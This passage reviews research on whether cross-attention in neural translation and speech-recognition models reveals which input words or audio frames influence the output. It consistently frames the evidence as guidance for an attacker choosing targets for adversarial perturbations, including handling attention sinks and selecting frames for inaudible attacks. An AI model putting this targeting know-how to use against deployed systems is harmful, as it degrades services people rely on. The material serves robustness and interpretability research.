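Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the experiment to translation. Their German-to-English model is an LSTM with one set of attention weights per output token. At each step they replaced the weights, checked whether the model still chose the same token, and returned to the original translation before the next step so that a changed token couldn't affect later ones.

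In one German sentence, the model attended mostly to "verfügbar" while translating it as "accessible". Moradi and colleagues moved all of that weight from "verfügbar" to "alle" ("all"), and the model still wrote "accessible".

They tried three kinds of counterfactual weights on the whole test set: weights shuffled so that a different word ranked highest, equal weights, and the original weights with the highest-weighted position removed and the rest scaled up. They also ran diagnostic tests, including one that kept only the highest-weighted position. The table gives the percentage of output tokens that stayed the same. Function words are words such as "the" and "of", and here also punctuation and the end-of-sentence token.

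| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33 | 6 |
| Equal | 53 | 11 |
| Top position removed | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68 | 21 |
| Only the top position kept | 71 | 83 |
| All weights set to zero | 9 | 0 |

The model produced the same token under at least one of three counterfactual sets of attention weights for 68% of function words and 21% of content words. Roughly two thirds of the tokens were function words, so this amounts to about 53% of all the output. These figures are lower bounds, because other weights might have produced the same token where these three didn't. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's decisions.

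Two other rows of the table are more useful to an attacker. Removing the most attended position changed 85% of content words, while removing all the other positions changed only 17%, so the most attended position usually mattered more than the rest combined. The difference was much smaller for function words, at 48% and 29%.

This is good evidence for attention in an LSTM translator, but it doesn't test an attack. Moradi and colleagues removed an encoder vector at one step, whereas an attacker changes an input word, which affects the vectors at other positions and every step of the translation. Their test also counts a switch to a synonym, such as from "accessible" to "available", as a change. When Hsieh and colleagues attacked classifiers, attention was much better at identifying influential words in LSTMs than in BERT.

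Function words probably survive because the decoder can often predict them from the English words before them. Content words can survive for the same reason. "Bit" and "course", which usually complete phrases like "a little bit" and "of course", survived 88% and 87% of the time. But the decoder still needs some information from the source. When all the weights were set to zero, only commas survived.

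The gap between word types suggests ranking source tokens only by the attention they get from content words. Adding up all the rows of the attention matrix, as Ni and colleagues did, counts every output token equally, including the many function words whose weights are a weaker guide to what the model needs. Suppose a translation has two content words and four function words. Source word A gets a weight of 0.6 from each content word and 0.1 from each function word, while source word B gets 0.1 from each content word and 0.4 from each function word. B ranks first when all six rows are added up (1.8 to 1.6), but A ranks first when only the content rows are counted (1.2 to 0.2). A is probably the better target for an attacker who wants to change the content of the translation.

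The choice matters even more for an attack that uses only the first row, because many English sentences begin with a function word. The row for the end-of-sentence token is probably the least useful. The model still produced that token 94% of the time under counterfactual weights, and Moradi and colleagues suggest that the token depends on hidden units that track length. The attention weights at the final step are therefore unlikely to show an attacker which word to change to cut a translation short.

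### Alignment and influence

A source word is aligned with an output word if the output word translates it, and it influences the output word if changing it would change the model's choice. The aligned word is often the influential one, but not always. In "She sat on the bank of the river", a French translator might render "bank" as "rive". "Bank" is the aligned word, but "river" rules out "banque", which means a financial bank. An attacker could therefore change the translation of "bank" by replacing only "river".

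Attention is an unreliable guide to alignment. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, quotes a finding by Koehn and Knowles that the two can "dramatically diverge". *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) attributes the difference to attention on context words that influence the translation. If so, some alignment errors help an attacker find words worth changing, such as "river" when the model attends to it while translating "bank" as "rive".

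Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied another source of alignment errors, output words that depend mostly on the translation so far. In a German-to-English transformer, they added slight random noise first to all the source embeddings and then to the embeddings of the words already written, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied each time. In a sentence that begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English words before it, especially "ladies". In "begin by thanking", "by" depended on "begin".

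In these cases the model gave most of its cross-attention to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop. This alignment is wrong, since "gentlemen" doesn't translate a full stop. But the value vectors of these tokens are close to zero, so the weights correctly indicate that the model is taking little from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà can therefore say that attention fails at alignment but still largely explains the predictions.

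This evidence concerns how much the source as a whole matters at each step. The noise affects all the source words at once, so it can't test whether attention ranks them correctly. An attacker can use the result to decide which rows of the attention matrix to trust, but not to confirm that the top word in a row is the right one to change.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also counted how often each type of output word gave more than half of its attention to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop. The share was 49.1% for prepositions, 24% for nouns, 12.4% for verbs, 9.4% for determiners such as "the", and 4.5% for auxiliary verbs. This fits poorly with a simple division between function words and content words, because nouns did so more often than determiners.

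It also fits poorly with the results of Moradi and colleagues. In their model, "the" stayed the same under counterfactual attention 82% of the time, and "is" did so 88% of the time. If the two models behave alike, both often output determiners and auxiliaries without needing the source words they attend to. The models differ in architecture and training data, so this is only a possibility. Still, an attacker shouldn't assume that a row is informative just because its weight falls on ordinary words.

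The smaller weights in a row can be informative even when a sink takes most of the attention. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the end-of-sentence token and final full stop to zero and used the highest remaining weight, the alignment error rate in the best layer fell from 47.7 to 39.3. Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-weighted attention lowered it slightly less, to 41.4.

### What sinks do to a list of targets

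In some models, the sinks receive nearly all the attention weight. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured cross-attention in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They translated 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages and added up the weights over all layers, heads and output steps. The table shows how the weight was distributed, in percent.

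| Translation into | End of sentence and other special tokens | Language tags | Punctuation | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 16.5 |
| Kikuyu | 86.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Somali | 82.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Luo | 85.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 9.2 |

Mutisya and Mugane attribute almost all of the special tokens' share to the end-of-sentence token. The pattern also held in other languages. When 200 of the same sentences were translated into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, ordinary tokens received 17% to 20% of the weight.

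An attack that takes the top $k$ tokens would work badly here, because the top three could easily be the end-of-sentence token, the full stop and the language tag, leaving the attacker with no words to change. The sentences averaged about 22 tokens. If 20 of those are ordinary tokens, each gets an average of 0.46% of the weight in translation into Luo. The language tag, which tells the model which language it is reading, gets 2%, and a full stop could get up to 3.1% if it is the only punctuation mark. A word would need more than four times the average weight to outrank the tag.

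Sampling in proportion to the weights has the same problem. For a sentence translated into Luo, five draws would select fewer than one ordinary token on average. Since Zeng and Xiong's sampling attack beat random selection, either the sink in their model was much weaker or they excluded sink tokens. Sink strength does vary. In the model studied by Raunak and colleagues, the last source token received an average of 25% of the weight in the final layer.

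Mutisya and Mugane recommend setting the weights on special tokens, tags and punctuation to zero, then rescaling each row so that the remaining weights sum to 1. An attacker should skip the rescaling because it would make rows with little weight on source words count as much as the others. Mutisya and Mugane did not test whether the filtered weights identify the words that influence the translation.

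Removing sinks from the list could also discard a useful target. If a full stop has 80% of a head's weight and a value of zero, it adds nothing to the mixture. But if the attacker deletes it and nothing else changes, the softmax scales up the remaining weights fivefold, and the mixture becomes five times as large. Deleting a final full stop would also change the sentence's meaning much less than most attacks do. The attack may well fail, because the model could shift the weight to the end-of-sentence token, which was already the main sink in four of the five models that Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained.

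### Testing the ranking by the damage

The experiment closest to the attacker's question is in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019). He, Tu and colleagues ranked the words of each source sentence in several ways, altered the top-ranked words, and measured the fall in BLEU. The attention ranking scored each source word by its largest weight for any output word in the last decoder layer of a transformer, which they found worked better than adding up the weights.

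They altered words in three ways: deleting them, zeroing their embeddings, or replacing them with other words of the same part of speech. Deletion did the most damage and replacement the least. In Chinese-to-English translation, altering the words ranked highest by attention lowered BLEU more than altering random words with all three methods.

The experiment also tested choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives at random, a control that the hybrid attack by Ni and colleagues lacked. This worked only slightly better than choosing at random from all the words, and worse than choosing by attention. At least in this transformer, attention did more than help the attack avoid function words.

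Integrated gradients did better still. This method starts with all the source embeddings at zero, moves them to their real values in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_m^n=\frac{x_m-x'_m}{S}\sum_{k=0}^{S}\frac{\partial F_n\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{S}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_m}$$

Here $F_n$ is the probability of output word $n$, $x_m$ is the embedding of source word $m$, $x'$ is the all-zero starting point, and $S$ is the number of steps. Adding the scores over the output words gives one score per source word. When He and colleagues altered five words per sentence, BLEU was more than 4 points lower if they chose the words by integrated gradients than if they chose them at random. Choosing by attention lowered BLEU by about 1 point less than integrated gradients did, which suggests that attention beat random selection by roughly 3 points.

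Attention also ranked between random selection and integrated gradients for English-French and English-Japanese in both directions, and in an older recurrent model. So the order of the three methods doesn't depend on one language pair or architecture.

The extra point of damage takes much more computation. He et al. used 300 steps, so each output word needs about 300 gradients, whereas attention needs a single forward pass. Their result also may not hold for rankings that use fewer gradients. Zeng and Xiong's gradient sampling, which used one gradient per sentence, did worse than random selection.

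He and colleagues also blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by how much BLEU fell. This method worked better than integrated gradients when they altered one word but worse when they altered two or more, probably because the words that do the most damage individually don't necessarily do the most damage together. The method also requires a reference translation.

All these scores measure influence rather than error, since BLEU also falls when the model correctly translates an altered sentence. Replacing a word with another of the same part of speech keeps the sentence grammatical but turns it into nonsense. The experiment is good evidence that cross-attention identifies influential words in a transformer translator, but it is still unknown whether it identifies the words whose synonyms would cause mistranslations.

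### Attention maps as hints for a student model

Attention did better than integrated gradients in an experiment published in March 2026. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compared eight ways of scoring source words by how much they help a second model translate. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give a trained translation model, the teacher, a source sentence and its reference translation, and compute a map with one score for each pair of source and target tokens.
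2. Train a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs, combining each map with the attention scores inside the student before the softmax.
3. Give the student new source sentences with their maps and measure the BLEU of its translations.

They tried adding the map to the attention scores, multiplying the two, averaging them, and replacing the scores with the map. Multiplication worked best. The table shows the student's BLEU for translation into English when the teacher was Marian-MT, a transformer, and the maps went into the student's encoder.

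| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Random numbers | 23.0 | 24.9 | 38.0 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient length | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |

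Attention raised BLEU by 20.0 points for German, 28.8 for French and about 26 for Arabic. Value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the output vector changes, did about as well. GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over noisy inputs and random starting points, helped least. The two methods missing from the table, DeepLIFT and input times gradient, performed much like gradient length.

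These gains are so large because the maps contain information about the answer. Each map has one column per token of the reference translation, and the student receives the map even at test time. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores only as a way to compare the maps. They also repeated the test with the teacher's own translations in place of the references. For German to English, the student's BLEU score against the teacher's output rose from 54.6 to 75.4 with attention maps and to 74.2 with value zeroing.

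The results are weak evidence that attention would make a better attack. A map can help the student by showing alignment, or which source word each output word translates. For "rive", a map that points to "bank" may well help more than one that points to "river", even if "river" is the better word to attack. Wiegreffe and Pinter also passed attention weights from one model to another, but their LSTM computed the weights without seeing the correct label.

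The results also depended on where the maps entered the student. Most maps lowered BLEU when used in cross-attention, which seems the natural place for a map of source and target tokens. Multiplying by the attention map there lowered BLEU by 0.2 points for German, 7.2 for French and 14.5 for Arabic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map's columns stop matching the output as soon as the student produces something other than the reference.

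Part of attention's lead may come from the choice of layers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged attention over all layers but computed most of the gradient scores at the first one. For German, input times gradient gave a BLEU of 33.7 at the first layer and 37.7 at the last encoder layer. This difference is a third of the gap between input times gradient and attention.

They then trained another transformer to predict the maps from the source and target sentences. The better it predicted the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token, the more that type of map had helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 across the eight methods. Its accuracy in reproducing the whole map was much more weakly related to BLEU. This suggests that most of the useful information is in the top few tokens, which helps an attacker who changes only a few. But a transformer can reproduce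 attention maps especially easily, so the test may favour attention.

The most useful result for an attacker comes from the other teacher, mBART, whose attention falls mostly on the last source token. For German, multiplying by its attention maps raised BLEU from 26.1 to 39.0, while adding them lowered it to 25.0. Value zeroing raised it to 51.4. Value zeroing gives a low score to a sink whose value vector is already near zero, so it is less likely to rank such a sink first. Applying the damage test by He and colleagues to value zeroing, on a model with a strong sink such as NLLB-200, would show whether it also picks better words to attack.

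## Cross-attention measured against saliency in speech models

Developers of speech recognisers often use cross-attention to estimate when the speaker said each word. This assumes that the audio with the highest attention weights produced the word. Papi and colleagues tested the assumption by masking parts of the input, measuring how much the output changed, and comparing these changes with the weights.

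Their models take a spectrogram as input, a grid of the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The models shorten the time axis by a factor of four before the main encoder layers, so each encoder position covers about 40 milliseconds. A ten-second recording has about 250 positions, many more than a typical written sentence has tokens.

### Masking the audio and masking the encoder's output

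To measure the importance of the audio, Papi and colleagues used a method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SPES*. It produces a saliency map of the spectrogram for each output token:

1. Group neighbouring cells of the spectrogram with similar energy into patches, using three patch sizes.
2. Set about half of the patches, chosen at random, to zero. After normalisation, zero is the average energy of the recording.
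3. Give the model the masked audio and the words it had originally written up to that point, and measure how much its probabilities for the next token change.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times, and score each cell by the average change over the runs that masked it.

The change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $P'$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')=\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

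If masking changes two tokens' probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero if nothing changes. Because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, it also reflects changes in the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose. Fucci and colleagues found that the divergence identified important audio better than the change in the chosen token's probability alone.

Papi and colleagues made a second map by masking the encoder's output instead of the audio. They set each encoder vector to zero with probability 0.7, repeated this 20,000 times as before, and scored the map the same way.

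The two maps differ when the encoder moves information between positions. Suppose it copies information about a vowel from position 10 to position 12, where the decoder reads it. Masking the audio at position 10 then changes the output, but masking the encoder's output has the most effect at position 12. If the attention weight also peaks at 12, it matches the encoder map but not the input map. A higher correlation with the encoder map than with the input map is therefore a sign of context mixing, which breaks the assumption that each encoder position still represents its own piece of the input.

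### Which layers and heads agree best

The smallest of the three models has 125 million parameters and only transcribes English. The other two, with 474 and 878 million parameters, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. All three have a transformer decoder and a Conformer encoder, which combines self-attention with convolutions. The test recordings are speeches from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

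To compare the input map with the attention weights, Papi and colleagues kept the highest saliency score among the cells that each encoder position covers. They left out the start and end of the sentence and normalised the weights at each position to reduce the effect of attention sinks. For each recording, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the weights and the saliency scores over all output tokens and positions, then averaged the correlations across recordings. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers follow a perfect rising line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

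The table shows the correlations with the input map for the smallest model.

| Decoder layer | Best single head | Average of the eight heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| 6 | 0.517 | 0.588 |

Averaging over heads beat the best single head in every layer except the third. The average over all heads and layers reached 0.577, just below the 0.588 for layer 6. In the larger models, the best single layer was the fourth or fifth of six, or the eighth, ninth or tenth of twelve. Averaging over all layers beat every single layer in six of the eight combinations of model and task, and was at most 0.006 below the best layer in the other two. Someone without saliency maps to guide the choice would therefore lose little by averaging over all heads and layers.

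Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, found that selecting heads located words in time better than averaging over the upper half of the layers. They studied the medium version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which has 384 cross-attention heads. On one dataset, using the best head for each recording gave an F1 score of 76.0 for word boundaries, where a boundary counted as correct if it was within 50 milliseconds of the true one. Averaging gave 64.0. Twenty heads supplied the best alignment for 72% of the recordings, and some of them were in the lower half of the decoder.

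This comparison favours single heads, because Yeh and colleagues used the correct boundaries to pick the best one for each recording. A fixed set of heads that Whisper uses for timestamps scored only 41.2, so a poor choice of heads can be much worse than a plain average. Yeh and colleagues tested alignment, whereas Papi and colleagues tested influence.

A compromise is to average a few good heads. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) selects ten Whisper heads one at a time, adding whichever most improves the match with known word timings, and then trains their average to follow the timings. Training the average lets each head specialise in a different aspect of the sound. If heads also specialise in models without this training, that would explain why averages agree better with saliency than single heads do. An attacker could select heads the same way, using saliency maps for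 a few recordings instead of word timings.

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, choose heads without any reference data. They give more weight to heads whose attention is concentrated on a few positions. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the factor is

$$w_{l,h}=\left(1-\frac{H_{l,h}}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $H_{l,h}$ is the entropy of the head's attention weights, $T$ is the number of positions and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours concentrated heads. A head that spreads its attention evenly gets a factor of 0, and one that puts it all on a single position gets 1. The risk for an attacker is that a head fixed on an attention sink also gets a factor close to 1.

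### How much of the gap is context mixing

The next table compares the correlations with the two maps, using attention averaged over all heads and layers.

| Task and model size | Input map | Encoder map |
|---|---|---|
| English recognition, 125M | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English recognition, 474M | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English recognition, 878M | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian recognition, 474M | 0.539 | 0.594 |
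| Italian recognition, 878M | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| English to Italian, 474M | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English to Italian, 878M | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Italian to English, 474M | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English, 878M | 0.492 | 0.633 |

Attention agreed better with the encoder map in every row, by 0.03 to 0.18. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to context mixing and put its influence at 6.6% to 16.7%. These percentages appear to be the difference divided by the encoder correlation, but they fit only the 474-million-parameter model. The same calculation gives 5% to 23% over all nine rows.

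Context mixing may not explain the whole gap, because some of it may come from how the researchers compress the input map. They have to remove its frequency axis before the comparison, while the encoder map already has one score per position. In a preliminary test on the smallest model, averaging the cells' saliency instead of taking the maximum lowered the correlation from 0.572 to 0.459, a larger drop than the gap in six of the nine rows.

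*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) also suggests that encoders in this kind of model mix context less than one might expect. It examines French words such as "livre" and "livres" ("book" and "books"), which sound the same, so the listener has to work out the number from a word such as "les". In Whisper, the sound of "les" contributed little to the encoder's vectors for the noun. The decoder relied mostly on the "les" it had already written.

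An attacker who makes the model mishear "les" could also change "livres", even if the attention weights for "livres" point only to the noun. The saliency maps would miss this indirect effect too, because SPES keeps the original preceding words when it measures the next one.

### What "half" of the relevance means

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of the input's relevance and, at best, 52% to 75% of the encoder output's. In the detailed results, the input figure is 49% to 63%. These percentages are the table's correlation coefficients multiplied by 100, which range from 0.485 to 0.633 for the input and from 0.519 to 0.752 for the encoder output.

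Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. By that measure, attention accounts for roughly 24% to 40% of the variation in the input map's saliency scores and 27% to 57% in the encoder map's. These percentages are approximate because the published correlations are averages over recordings. Neither the correlations nor the percentages measure how much of the important audio attention finds or how much damage an attack could do.

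Some of the disagreement between cross-attention and SPES may come from SPES itself. It estimates importance using random masks that each hide about half of the spectrogram, and a sound can matter more when much of its context is missing than it does in the intact recording an attacker starts with. Papi and colleagues acknowledge that SPES may introduce some error, but they chose it because removing the audio it ranks highest quickly ruins the output.

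Normalising the weights also removes the totals that an attacker would use to rank positions, which limits how useful the correlations are for choosing attack targets. Suppose one position has attention weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for three output tokens, and another has 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04. After normalisation, both have the values 0, 1.22 and −1.22, although the first had ten times as much weight. The correlation can therefore measure how well attention matches a sound to the right output token, but not how well it shows which sounds matter more to the whole sentence.

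### Removing the most attended audio

Papi and colleagues ran a deletion test on their smallest model, though they did not attack any of their models. They ranked the audio frames (the columns of the spectrogram) by importance, set them to zero in steps of 5%, and measured the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, missing and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The score is the area under the resulting curve, with a maximum of 100. A higher score means that the ranking removed important audio earlier.

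Attention scored 41.2, and saliency scored 52.9 when it was also limited to one value per position. The full saliency map, which allows individual cells of the spectrogram to be removed, scored 91.3. Most of the difference between attention and the full map therefore comes from the missing frequency information. Each token's saliency was concentrated in particular frequency bands, typically below 2,000 Hz. Removing cells by saliency can target those bands throughout a recording, which cross-attention can't do because it doesn't show which frequencies matter.

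The test has no random control, so it doesn't show whether attention was better than chance. If the error rate rose in a straight line from the model's normal 9.5% to 100%, the area under that line would be about 55, which is more than either ranking of whole frames achieved. He et al. included random selection in their similar test on text translation, and attention performed better.

Ranjan and colleagues compared attention with other ways of ranking audio on the largest version of Whisper. They removed the top-ranked audio and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell, using a normalised score where lower is better. Raw attention scored 0.58, masking stretches of audio 0.60 and integrated gradients 0.65. The estimated variation between runs was 0.03 to 0.07, so the first two are effectively tied. A method that combined attention with gradients scored 0.51, and their own method scored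 0.45. Without the extra weight for concentrated heads, their method scored 0.57, almost the same as raw attention.

Attention can therefore rank stretches of audio about as well as simple masking, although it did worse than SPES in the study by Papi and colleagues. SPES is a more demanding comparison because it uses fine patches and 20,000 masks per map.

### Correlation and the top few targets

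Papi and colleagues chose Pearson over rank correlation because many saliency scores are close to zero, and the order among them means little. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, make the same argument with an invented example. Two methods score the words of a film review:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
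| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99, while Kendall's τ is −0.43 because the two methods rank the six unimportant words in opposite order. Pearson is the more sensible measure of whether the methods agree that "great" matters. An attacker who changes one word would pick "great" with either method. But one who changes three would pick "great", "is" and "Rashomon" with method A, and "great", "old" and "The" with method B, so the two choices share only one word despite the high Pearson correlation.

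Top-$k$ overlap measures this directly. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines it as the share of features that appear in the top $k$ of both rankings. For the film review, the overlap is 1 at $k=1$ and one third at $k=3$. For cross-attention, it would measure the share of positions an attacker would change that are also among those with the highest saliency.

The result needs a comparison with chance. If one ranking is random, the expected overlap is $k/n$ for an input of $n$ positions, so with 250 positions it is 4% for the top 10 and 40% for the top 100. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that agreement between methods generally rises as $k$ approaches the length of the text, so a high overlap at a large $k$ is weak evidence that two methods agree. A second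 SPES map made with different random masks would give an upper reference point, since attention is unlikely to match SPES better than two SPES maps match each other.

A further adjustment for speech is to add up the scores within each word before taking the top $k$, which would avoid counting near misses as failures. If attention selects positions 100 to 102 and saliency selects 103 to 105, the overlap is zero, although the two selections are only 120 milliseconds apart. The average word in the French recordings of Mohebbi and colleagues lasted 369 milliseconds, so both selections could easily be inside the same word.

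A high overlap would not show that changing those positions makes a good attack. The design in *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2021) could test this. Wu and Rajan attack speech recognisers by altering sounds that listeners can't hear because louder sounds mask them. The attack can alter every frame, only the important frames (those whose removal changes the transcript), or the same number of random frames. In most of their tests, altering the important frames did more damage than altering random ones but less than altering every frame.

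The main advantage of altering only the important frames was better sound quality. In one version of the attack on the recogniser DeepSpeech, this gave a word error rate of 41% and a quality score of 3.93 out of 4.5, compared with 44% and 3.22 when all frames were altered. But it took 155 seconds per recording, compared with 3.5 seconds for altering all frames. Most of that time was spent finding the important frames, because the attack had to mask each frame in turn and transcribe the result.

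Cross-attention scores from a single run of a surrogate model could replace that search. Altering the same number of frames chosen by attention, by masking and at random would show how much of the damage remains when attention chooses the frames.
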